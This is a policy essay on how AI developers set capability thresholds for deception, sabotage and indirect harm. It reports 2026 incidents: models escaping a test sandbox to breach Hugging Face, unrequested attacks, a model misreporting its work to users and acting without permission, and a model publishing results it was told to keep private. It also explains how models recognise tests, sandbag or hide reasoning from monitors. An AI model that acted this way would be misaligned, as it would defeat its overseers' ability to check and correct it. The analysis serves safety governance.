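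Anthropic does not have to get a review like METR's just because a model crosses the sabotage threshold. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it must have outsiders with no financial interest in the company review a risk report if a model has crossed the separate threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. It must also get a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. A model could therefore be trusted and well-placed enough to cross the sabotage threshold while Anthropic alone judged whether it was safe.

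### Is deception a danger in itself?

One view is that a model's deception of its developers and users (as opposed to the public) only multiplies other dangers. Suppose a model could help make a weapon, and its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse it. If the model weakens those safeguards so they stop only 80, then 20 attempts succeed instead of one. But if the model has no useful information about weapons, there is no such danger to multiply.

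This seems to be roughly why OpenAI treats undermining safeguards as a Research Category. On this view, deception needs no threshold of its own, because the developer can wait until a model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks and then check whether the safeguards would still work if the model were deceptive.

The developer may have the order wrong. It tests a model to learn whether the model has crossed those other thresholds, and a deceptive model might distort the tests, so the developer has to look for deception first. OpenAI's response to sandbagging partly deals with this, because a cautious estimate of a model's ability could put the model over another threshold, but OpenAI has to notice the sandbagging first.

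The other view is that deception can be dangerous without any other special ability. The model that hid a flaw in the railway's signals needed only programming skill and people's trust in its work, not knowledge of weapons.

A defender of the first view could reply that sabotaged safety research still causes a catastrophe only through some further danger, such as a weapon or a later model that escapes control. Anthropic's pathways are consistent with that, since each only makes a later catastrophe more likely. But such sabotage could weaken the defences against every danger at once, including dangers from models that don't exist yet, so a threshold tied to what the present model knows about weapons would be reached too late.

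If deception is dangerous in itself, it needs its own threshold, but that threshold can't be just the ability or willingness to deceive. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, like other recent models, sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. If this behavior were enough to cross the threshold, most leading models would cross it, and the rule would not help anyone decide which ones to worry about.

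Both views are partly right, and they call for different rules. Because deception can hide other abilities, a developer that sees signs of it should distrust favourable test results and allow a larger safety margin, even if the model hasn't crossed any other threshold. Google's level for stealth and situational awareness comes closest to this, since it applies regardless of what the model knows about weapons. Sabotage requires trust and access more than unusual skill, so the threshold for it should depend on the model's job, as Anthropic's does. For example, a developer should have to make a new safety argument before it lets a model run the safety tests on its own successor, even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

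## Should indirect harm have to meet the same threshold as direct harm?

Most companies and legislators haven't said explicitly whether indirect harm should have to meet the same threshold as direct harm, though their rules often imply an answer. There are four main positions, and a person can hold different ones for different kinds of harm.

The simplest approach is to set one severity threshold for all harm, direct or indirect. On this view, 10,000 deaths caused by a lie are as intolerable as 10,000 caused by a pathogen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, come closest to this view. They suggest deciding how much harm is too much, and at what probability, and then using that limit to help set capability thresholds. Because the limit can use the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths, it can also be equally strict for each. They warn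 that without such a limit, a company might unintentionally accept much more risk from one capability, such as persuasion, than from another, such as autonomy.

Another position is that indirect harm should have to meet a higher threshold or require stronger proof. New York's original RAISE Act took this approach to harm that came about through another person's choice. OpenAI's rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable doesn't mention whether the harm is direct or indirect, but it similarly makes harm from persuasion less likely to qualify, because persuasion usually works slowly.

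People can also think that indirect harm is just as serious as direct harm but that capability thresholds are the wrong tool for it. They would instead rely on tools such as monitoring, consumer law, election law and the EU's ban on manipulative practices. OpenAI gave similar reasons when it dropped its persuasion category.

The last position is that developers should act earlier on deception than on other dangers, because a model that deceives its testers weakens every safeguard that depends on testing. Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where "intolerable" describes risks that no benefit could justify. For ordinary misinformation, however, they prefer limits on particular uses of a model.

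### Three ways to add ten deaths

An example with invented numbers helps separate the route a harm takes from the pattern of deaths it causes. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. That adds 0.001 × 10,000, or 10, expected deaths a year.

If a health chatbot misleads 10,000 people a year about a medical treatment and raises each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 10 expected deaths a year. If another model deceives a single official who decides whether a large dam is safe, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is the same.

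| | Attack | Health chatbot | Deceived official |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the model misleads | None | 10,000 | 1 |
| Expected extra deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Most likely number of extra deaths | 0 | About 10 | 0 |
| Extra deaths in the worst 1 in 1,000 years | 10,000 | Just over 20 | 10,000 |

The official's case is indirect, like the chatbot's, but its deaths follow the same pattern as the attack's. In both, almost every year passes without a death, but there is a small chance of a catastrophe. The chatbot causes about ten deaths every year and almost never many more, assuming that one user's death doesn't make another's more likely.

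Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries often set separate limits for these two patterns. Many cap any one person's risk of death at about one in a million per year. The chatbot adds a risk of one in a thousand for each user, which is a thousand times that limit. The attack adds only one in a million to each resident's risk if its victims could be anyone in a city of 10 million.

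Limits on large accidents reverse the ranking. For the transport of dangerous substances, British safety authorities treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. The attack and the deceived official each add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event killing 10,000 people, while the chatbot doesn't cause any event of that size.

OpenAI's framework has something like the second kind of limit, because it counts only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands. A chatbot that killed ten of its users every year would be very unsafe by the standards of other industries, but it would fall far below that threshold.

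### Do equal deaths deserve equal weight?

The argument for a single threshold is that a death is equally bad whether the harm was direct or indirect. The family of a patient who died because they were misled has lost as much as the family of someone killed in an attack.

An attack that killed ten thousand people in a day would overwhelm hospitals and might bring down a government, which could lead to more deaths. It would also happen too fast for anyone to learn from the first few victims in time to save the rest. A single threshold for direct and indirect harm can include these further harms. They support a stricter limit on disasters, but they give no reason to be stricter about an attack than about a deceived official who causes the same disaster.

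The greater difficulty is that nobody can yet calculate the numbers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. Companies have made little progress in setting such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0 per cent on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as a quantified severity and probability. For now, a common unit is more useful for finding large inconsistencies between thresholds than for deciding exactly where to set each one.

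### Does a free choice break the chain?

People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot still make their own decisions, so perhaps the developer shouldn't answer for the results. English law gives this argument some support. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that someone who helps to supply an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies.

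The argument fails when the choice isn't informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says that courts in Britain and America normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and then whether the act was close enough to the harm to be its "proximate" cause. A later person's act can break the chain between the defendant's act and the harm only if that person acts voluntarily, is a responsible agent, intends the harm or is at least reckless about it, and has a motive that the defendant didn't supply.

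A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen meets all these conditions, but a nurse who gives a fatal dose because a model lied to her doesn't, since she was at most careless. If a user's free choice were a good reason for leniency, the developer whose model helped the terrorist would deserve more of it than the developer whose model deceived the nurse, which is the opposite of how most safety frameworks treat them.

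So a free choice by the person in the middle can't explain why deception should have to meet a higher threshold. Someone who helps a terrorist can still be guilty, because criminal law has separate rules for accomplices, which can apply even if their help didn't cause the crime.

The condition about motive matters especially for persuasion. Suppose a model persuades a man with no violent plans to attack a mosque. He acts freely and means to kill, but the model gave him his motive, so his choice may not break the causal chain from the model to the attack. In that respect, the model is more closely connected to the attack than one that gives instructions to someone who has already decided to kill.

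Other choices are only partly free. In *Wallace, R v* (The National Archives), a woman threw acid over a man and left him paralysed and in constant pain. He chose euthanasia in Belgium, and the trial judge ruled that this choice broke the causal chain between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. His request was a direct response to his injuries, unlike the free choice in *Kennedy*, according to a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018). Similarly, a chatbot might frighten a sick user or make him dependent on it, and then influence him to make a decision he would not otherwise have made.

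A supplier may face trial for a death even when the person who died knowingly took a dangerous substance. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy* describes the prosecution of a seller of DNP, a toxic chemical that some people take to lose weight. The defence argued that a customer who died had broken the chain of causation by taking it voluntarily. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this was enough to keep the manslaughter case from a jury.

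The argument from free choice is strongest for honest persuasion. If a chatbot accurately explains the risks of an operation and an adult then refuses the operation and dies, a capability threshold shouldn't count that death. But the argument covers only risks that people take for themselves. A parent who refuses treatment for a child, or an infected person who goes to work, puts other people at risk.

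According to *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992), the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré argued that courts base these rules on ordinary judgements about causes. But courts use the rules to assign blame after harm has occurred, while a capability threshold is meant to prevent it. Aviation regulators, for example, require airlines to screen their staff and control access to aircraft, even though a hijacker bears full responsibility for a hijacking.

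### Are indirect causes harder to prove?

After an attack, investigators could probably find out whether the attacker had used a model. Tracing deaths to the health chatbot would be much harder. Suppose 1 per cent of its 10,000 users would have died that year anyway. The chatbot raises the expected number of deaths from 100 to 110, but even without it, chance would produce 110 or more in about one year in six. Nobody could tell from the total alone that anything was wrong, and doctors could not tell which deaths the chatbot had caused.

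The chatbot is easier to study than the attack before any harm occurs. Researchers can measure in an experiment how many people change a health decision after talking to it, and medical records may show how dangerous that decision is. No historical record could confirm the rise in the attack's probability from once in 1,000 years to once in 500. Experts also disagree widely about biological risks that don't involve AI. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate that an accidental laboratory release could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and even that range was heavily contested.

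Thresholds apply before harm occurs, so it makes little sense to demand stronger proof for every indirect danger. Demanding it makes more sense when the path to harm is long and the damage is intangible. For example, Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to show that AI misinformation caused a loss of trust in the press, or to measure such a loss.

Overlapping causes make this worse. A voter may hear the same lie from a chatbot, a newspaper and a cousin, and any one of them would have convinced him. Courts generally hold each wrongdoer liable if each one's act alone was enough to cause the harm. That rule doesn't work for a threshold based on added risk, because the chatbot added none if the voter would have believed the lie anyway.

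Koessler and colleagues suggest that rule-makers might count only first-order effects. Harm to a model's users and harm by criminals who use it would count, but the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. This rule would cover the health chatbot, but it is less clear whether it would cover the people below the dam, who neither used the model nor were attacked. Koessler and colleagues warn that the boundary of first-order effects can be blurry.

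### Can people notice the harm and correct it?

People have a chance to stop harm that spreads gradually, but not harm from a dam that fails without warning. If the chatbot's developer noticed the problem after four deaths and fixed it, the other six people would survive.

But spread-out harm isn't always easy to notice, as the chatbot's 110 deaths show. The people affected may also resist undoing it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's removal of persuasion, arguing that a very persuasive model could convince people not to undo the harm, and even that it wasn't very persuasive.

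This is a reasonable worry about models much more persuasive than today's, but the evidence so far doesn't support its strongest form. In the 2026 policy experiments that compared AI models with champion debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants, typically ten months later. That would be surprising if the models had made people resistant to correction. But the participants had only one conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every day.

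Whether people can correct a false belief in time also matters. A patient who stops taking insulin because of a lie may soon learn the truth, but he could die first. Misinformation about vaccines can do wider damage, as Raman and colleagues point out, because people who refuse them may infect others. In an epidemic, the chatbot's users would no longer face separate risks, and deaths in its worst year could far exceed 20.

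OpenAI's criteria rule out a firm threshold for slow harm that people can correct, whereas Raman and colleagues treat reversibility as one factor in how severe a harm is. Their approach is better because it lets a company give less weight to harm that people are likely to correct in time, without ignoring it. They also suggest setting firm limits first where defences are weakest. Physical defences against a biological attack often take much longer to build than a software patch, so Raman and colleagues would set a firm limit for biological weapons before cyberattacks. The same principle would apply to the deception of an official whose decisions nobody checks.

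### Limits on persuasion and legitimate speech

A model that can persuade someone to refuse a vaccine can probably also persuade them to get it. If developers made their models less persuasive, swindlers would lose a useful tool, but so would doctors, charities and political dissidents. If a government set the limit on persuasiveness, officials would have to decide which changes of opinion count as harm, and they might class criticism of themselves as manipulation.

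Weapons thresholds also restrict legitimate work, since virologists ask some of the same questions as terrorists. But dangerous biology is a fairly small body of knowledge, whereas people use persuasion in job applications, sermons, lawsuits and everyday arguments. A general limit on persuasive ability would therefore restrict far more legitimate activity.

This is a strong argument against such a limit, but it is weaker against narrower rules. Fraud is already a crime, so a threshold for models that defraud people would restrict little legitimate speech. The argument hardly applies to a model that falsifies a safety report, because nobody needs that ability to take part in public debate.

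Raman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by restricting where companies use a model instead of what it can discuss. They define misinformation as false information that isn't meant to deceive, such as a chatbot's mistakes. Because mistakes about medicine matter much more than mistakes about house plants, their proposal would bar a model from sensitive uses if its answers were too uncertain and the estimated risk was high. A regulator could enforce that rule by checking error rates, without judging anyone's opinions. But the rule would do little to stop a political group from using a general chatbot to write deliberate lies.

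### Thresholds that nobody can measure

A developer can't obey a limit if it can't tell when it has crossed that limit. Raman and colleagues say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same answer. Their proposals for weapons come fairly close to meeting this standard. One treats the risk as intolerable if a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. Another applies if the model takes a novice halfway to an expert's performance, as long as that is a gain of at least 10 points.

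Their threshold for misinformation is much vaguer. It covers false output that causes "immediate severe harms", which could get worse if the output spreads rapidly. They suggest that regulators could add figures for how far the misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but leave the figures as "x%" and "y%". Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed this threshold.

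This is a good reason not to hold back a model under a vague threshold, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may want to start with deaths, which are easier to count, but say regulators should not neglect disinformation just because it is harder to measure. A company can commit to studying a danger before it knows what result would be unacceptable.

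It could also make its estimates harder to manipulate by asking separate experts to estimate each step towards a harm, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. In the dam example, one group might estimate a 10 per cent chance that the model would deceive the official. Another might estimate a 1 per cent chance that his mistake would lead to a disaster. Multiplying the two gives the 0.1 per cent in the example. Both figures would be uncertain, but outsiders could see which one mattered more and challenge it.

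### A lower trigger for deception

The argument for acting early on deception is that it can keep developers from noticing when a model crosses other thresholds. Raman and colleagues describe a model that hides its knowledge of weapons during testing. The developer releases it as harmless, and a terrorist uses it to make a contagious pathogen. They therefore consider a model an intolerable risk if it can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

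If someone holds back a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns, courts often treat that person as a cause of the death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call this "double prevention", because the person prevents someone else from preventing the harm. A model that corrupts a safety test acts in much the same way. The comparison also helps explain why the trigger should come early, since removing a lifeguard is dangerous even before anyone is in trouble.

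Nobody can yet detect deception reliably, so Raman and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability that deception depends on. A model that guessed would be right about half the time if the examples were evenly divided. They would treat a model that was right at least 60 per cent of the time as an intolerable risk, and its developer would have to stop scaling it up, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Raman and colleagues are much less confident in this figure than in the general threshold.

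With only 100 examples, a model that guessed would score 60 or more about 3 per cent of the time, so a developer would need a larger set. The authors acknowledge that a deceptive model might also deliberately answer at random and stay at 50 per cent, however much it understood.

More importantly, a model can recognise a test without cheating on it, just as an honest bookkeeper may know when the auditors are in the building. METR suspected in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 might have behaved differently in tests it recognised, so leading models may already be past the 60 per cent threshold. Stopping work on all of them would be a drastic response to an ability that isn't evidence of bad intentions.

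A lower threshold makes more sense if crossing it has a milder consequence, because it takes less proof to justify more checking than to justify withholding a model. For example, when a model becomes good at recognising tests, its developer should stop relying on those tests alone and look for other evidence, such as how the model behaves in real use.

### What concentration explains

Much of the difference in how the rules treat these harms comes from how concentrated the deaths are. The health chatbot falls below OpenAI's severity bar and outside California's single-incident rule because its ten deaths happen separately. Neither would cover it even if it had made innocent mistakes instead of deceiving people.

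Concentration doesn't explain everything, because companies treat the deceived official differently from the attack even though the two cases have the same probability and death toll. The four largest developers' frameworks all have binding thresholds for biological weapons, but none has an equally firm one for deceiving a decision-maker. The European code comes closest, because its definition of harmful manipulation includes "high-stakes decision-makers". Anthropic's sabotage threshold might also apply if the official relied heavily on the model, but Anthropic commits only to reporting that risk.

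Whether testers can measure a danger seems to explain some of the cases that concentration doesn't:

| Danger | Could cause one huge disaster? | Can testers measure it? | Firm threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Yes | Fairly well | Yes, at all four companies |
| Nuclear attack | Yes | Poorly outside classified settings | Google only |
| Many ordinary cyberattacks | Not usually | Fairly well | Yes, at OpenAI |
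| Mass fraud | No | Fairly well | Yes, at Meta |
| False health advice | Not usually | Partly | No |
| Deceived official | Yes | Poorly | No |

Some companies have firm thresholds for mass fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, which usually spread their damage over many victims, while OpenAI has none for nuclear weapons. This comparison covers only six dangers and four companies, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, companies may have started with the dangers that already had experts and laws, such as weapons, which governments have studied for decades.

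If the case of the deceived official is left out mainly because the harm is hard to measure, that is a weak reason. Poor evidence makes an estimate of the danger less certain without reducing the danger itself.

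## Where does classifying models by capability fail?

Better tests would let companies set thresholds for some dangers they now leave out, but a company can measure a model's abilities correctly and still misjudge how dangerous it is. The incidents of 2026 suggest several ways this can happen. Most are specific to capability thresholds, but one could affect any rule a company writes for itself.

### Ability doesn't show what a model will do

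In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual guardrails, and a more capable unreleased model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models cheated by escaping their isolated environment and breaking into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

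A real attack on another company came from models that OpenAI had not classified as Critical, the top level of its framework and the one at which it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level. Astra, which became the first in September, played no part in the breach, Help Net Security reported.

A defender of thresholds could reply that OpenAI measured badly. Constantin reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to underestimating what the model could do. On this view, OpenAI could have applied stronger safeguards in time if it had known, so it needs better tests rather than a different kind of threshold.

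This is partly right, but ability doesn't explain why the models attacked Hugging Face. Many professional security testers could break into a company outside their assignment, and very few do. OpenAI had also misjudged where the danger lay. It said in an August post that it had focused its monitoring on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the breach happened during a test.

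The UK AI Security Institute tried to measure what models do without being asked. In September 2026, it reported that a pre-release version of Astra had completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own simulation, where models could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems.

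| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute: completed an unrequested attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: tried to cheat by attacking | 56% | 0% |

The tests differed in ways that could explain this. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and it counted completed attacks, while OpenAI counted attempts. Astra is better at hacking, so it might complete more attacks even if it were no more inclined to start them. But the results also suggest that a model has no single fixed propensity, because its behaviour depends heavily on the situation. A company that ran only one of these tests would wrongly predict the result of the other.

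OpenAI does act on behaviour as well as ability. In late September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal* two reasons, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

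Neither reason is based on a capability level. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it, so the company apparently thinks it can correct the behaviour without discarding the underlying abilities.

The case also shows that thresholds aren't a company's only check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision to withhold the model was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. That is a fair defence of the company, but it doesn't defend the thresholds. OpenAI has published the level of hacking ability at which it must add safeguards, but no comparable limit on how deceptive a model can be before the company must withhold it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it would also withhold a model with a slightly milder fault.

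### The same model can become more dangerous

A developer can make a model more dangerous by giving it more tools, running more copies of it or letting it work for longer, but the model's label usually stays the same.

A test of one agent alone wouldn't show what several hundred can do together. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the Hugging Face breach.

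How long a model runs also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for very long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. In one, Transformer reported, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and published them on the internet. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring whole sessions.

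Rare misbehaviour is especially hard to find in a small trial. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 99 per cent chance of involving no such harm. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks, they should expect about 100 harmful acts, although the model hasn't changed.

Use inside AI companies is growing particularly quickly. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used for writing internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Even if its models had become no more capable in that time, they would have had far more chances to corrupt the company's work. A malicious employee with access to an unrestricted model could also do damage that a member of the public couldn't.

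OpenAI's rules left a gap at the High level. They require safeguards before a model's release and, for cyber-capable models, before wide internal use, but the July test was neither a release nor wide internal use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new plane crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

A defender of capability thresholds could reply that good elicitation already accounts for any access someone might later give a model. That caution makes sense for help with weapons, but for sabotage and deception it would put nearly every competent model over the threshold.

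### Tests that a model recognises

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In an experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose about tenfold, from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. This single run doesn't show how often released models recognise tests. The true rate may be higher, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

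In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki predicts that the next generation of models will be better at recognising when they are being tested or trained, and that today's main methods of checking a model's alignment will become less reliable.

Developers have some defences against a model that hides what it knows. If it pretends not to know how to grow a virus, testers can retrain it, change the prompts or compare its answers with those of similar models. They may still be fooled, but the model does have the knowledge they are testing for.

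A test of deception is different, because a very good deceiver and an honest model may give exactly the same answers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model would cheat when nobody was watching. It runs a test that catches 90 per cent of such models if they don't recognise it, and never wrongly accuses an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is a cheat falls to about 1 per cent:

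(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

But if every cheating model recognises the test and behaves well, all models pass, and the chance is still 10 per cent. The developer can publish a passing result but has learned nothing from it. This is more likely the better a model is at deception, so the test is least informative about the most deceptive models, which matter most.

Not every model that recognises a test will cheat on it. Developers can also make tests more realistic or look at how a model behaves in real work. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises. Developers should track whether models recognise tests during training, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress.

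The same guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. Otherwise the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, and people monitoring that reasoning would miss misbehaviour. A limit on test recognition carries a similar risk. If a developer trained a model until the measured rate of recognition fell, the model might still recognise tests but stop writing about them.

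These measures can make a test result more trustworthy, but good behaviour in a test still doesn't prove good behaviour elsewhere. For deception, developers will need evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as evidence that their safeguards would hold even if it were hostile.

### Harms that combine several abilities

Company frameworks divide dangers into domains such as biology, hacking and manipulation, but a real attack can span more than one. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up access and then break into the employer's systems from inside.

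Suppose a model can get through a bank's technical defences in 1 per cent of attempts. It can also trick an employee into giving it access in 20 per cent of attempts, and with that access it succeeds half the time. Deception therefore works in 10 per cent of attempts, ten times as often as the technical attack. A cyber test with no people in it would give the 1 per cent figure, and a persuasion test would show that the model can fool some employees but not what it could do with the access it gained.

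One model can also make another more dangerous. For example, a model that hides the failures of a pathogen filter increases the danger from another model's knowledge of biology, even if neither model crosses the thresholds for both deception and biology.

Other dangers may not belong to any domain. Andrew Maynard's July 2026 paper in Future of Being Human, *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that company frameworks leave without an owner. He credits the companies with mapping risks diligently, but focuses on what their priorities omit.

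Companies could answer that their definitions are broad enough to cover combinations. OpenAI's Critical cyber level includes a model that can devise and carry out a new attack from only a general goal, and the definition doesn't rule out deceiving people along the way. OpenAI's research list also includes social engineering as part of a longer attack. Separate domains are also practical, because virologists and security engineers know different things and testers can't examine every combination, when just six domains make 15 possible pairs.

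This is a good reason to have separate domains, but not to test only within them. A company could choose a few realistic disasters, as Meta does, and test whether a model can carry out each one from start to finish, including the steps that involve people. These tests would still miss disasters that nobody had thought of.

### Rules that change as models approach them

OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt work on Critical models until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Two weeks before it classified Astra as Critical, it announced that it was rewriting that framework.

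OpenAI could also relax its requirements without rewriting its framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version lets the company adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

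Critics argue that a company's promise means little if the company can withdraw it as soon as keeping it would hurt the business. Capability thresholds are particularly open to this complaint. While models are far below a threshold, a strict promise barely constrains a company and may improve its reputation. The promise starts to constrain the company when a model gets close to the threshold, which is also when the company has spent the most money on the model and has the most to lose to rivals.

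The companies have a reasonable defence, because they wrote their first policies before anyone knew what very capable models would be like, and some of the rules turned out badly. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman has said that the older frameworks focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to the dangers of developing them. The breach at Hugging Face supports his point. New rules can also be stricter. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models at least as capable as Sol. Constantin reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity.

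Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally may be right, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made its pledge. The argument is therefore a better reason to think the pledge was unwise than an excuse for making it.

Companies need to be able to revise their policies, but loosening a policy should be harder than tightening it. A company could tighten its policy at once, but to loosen it, the company would have to keep the old rule for any model already in training or get an outside body to approve the change. Otherwise, people can't tell whether the company loosened its policy because it learned something or because its promise became inconvenient.

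Companies slowed down in 2026, though often for reasons other than thresholds. On 20 September, a network configuration error gave an OpenAI model limited internet access during training. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The clearest exception came in August, when OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical.

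### Safety cases

Many of these problems come from judging a model by one property. A safety case lets a developer consider the model's abilities, behaviour and access together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how this could work for a model that might secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The developer could argue that the model can't scheme in this way, that its scheming couldn't do serious harm, or that the safeguards would hold even if it tried to defeat them. Evidence that the model shares its developers' aims could support any of these arguments.

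The argument from safeguards is probably the most useful for very capable models, because it relies least on their honesty. Testers can tell a model to attack the safeguards and see whether it gets through. A model that held back could still mislead them, so this argument reduces the problem of evaluation awareness without removing it. Anthropic researchers anticipated this difficulty in 2024, when they sketched safety cases for a model whose developers could not rule out either a catastrophic ability or deliberate underperformance in tests.

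Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to improve a model's abilities significantly. But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. Its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, while its November post on managing risk also described protections for using a model inside the company and releasing it to the public.

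A company can also use a safety case to persuade itself of what it already wanted to believe. At present, the developer usually decides how strong the argument must be. Pachocki has proposed that leading developers try to find the flaws in each other's safety cases for new models by the time anyone first uses the models. That would help, but rivals have their own interests, and a developer may not want to show them its weaknesses.

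Safety cases don't entirely replace capability thresholds either. OpenAI decides which training runs need a safety case by predicting how much each run will improve a model. If it underestimates a model, as it did before the July breach, it may fail to write a safety case when it needs one.

### Triggers based on access or behaviour

A developer could tie its safeguards to what people let a model do. Anthropic's sabotage threshold already depends partly on access, and since August OpenAI has applied its strictest security rules to all cyber-related work, whichever model is involved. Those rules would have covered the July test even though OpenAI had underestimated the model.

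Access has the great advantage that engineers can check it by listing the systems a model can reach, whereas they can only estimate the model's motives. The main weakness is that access, like reliance, tends to grow in steps too small to prompt a review. It would help to hold reviews at fixed intervals, and to start each model with no access and grant only what each task needs.

Triggers based on propensity are less dependable, as the conflicting results for Astra and Sol show, but they can still reveal problems. If a model deceives its users in a test, the developer has good evidence of a problem and can hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety, because the test may have been unrealistic or the model may have recognised it. A company should therefore use these tests to block models but not to clear them. Google's exception does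 clear lower-tier models if they seem to behave well.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Reports of real incidents don't depend on anyone's forecast of what a model can do. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to such incidents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the main definitions.

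A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. The definition covers more than hacking, since an unauthorised payment or message can count, and it doesn't require injury or financial loss. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

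This covers indirect harm better than most thresholds do. If the railway's engineers found the planted flaw in their signalling software before any crash, the episode could well count as a control incident, even though California's law might not require a report.

The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an operator or attacker told the agent to do, such as deceiving voters for a propagandist or following hidden instructions that trick it into misbehaving. The distinction is sensible for studying loss of control, but it means these reports can't also serve as a record of manipulation.

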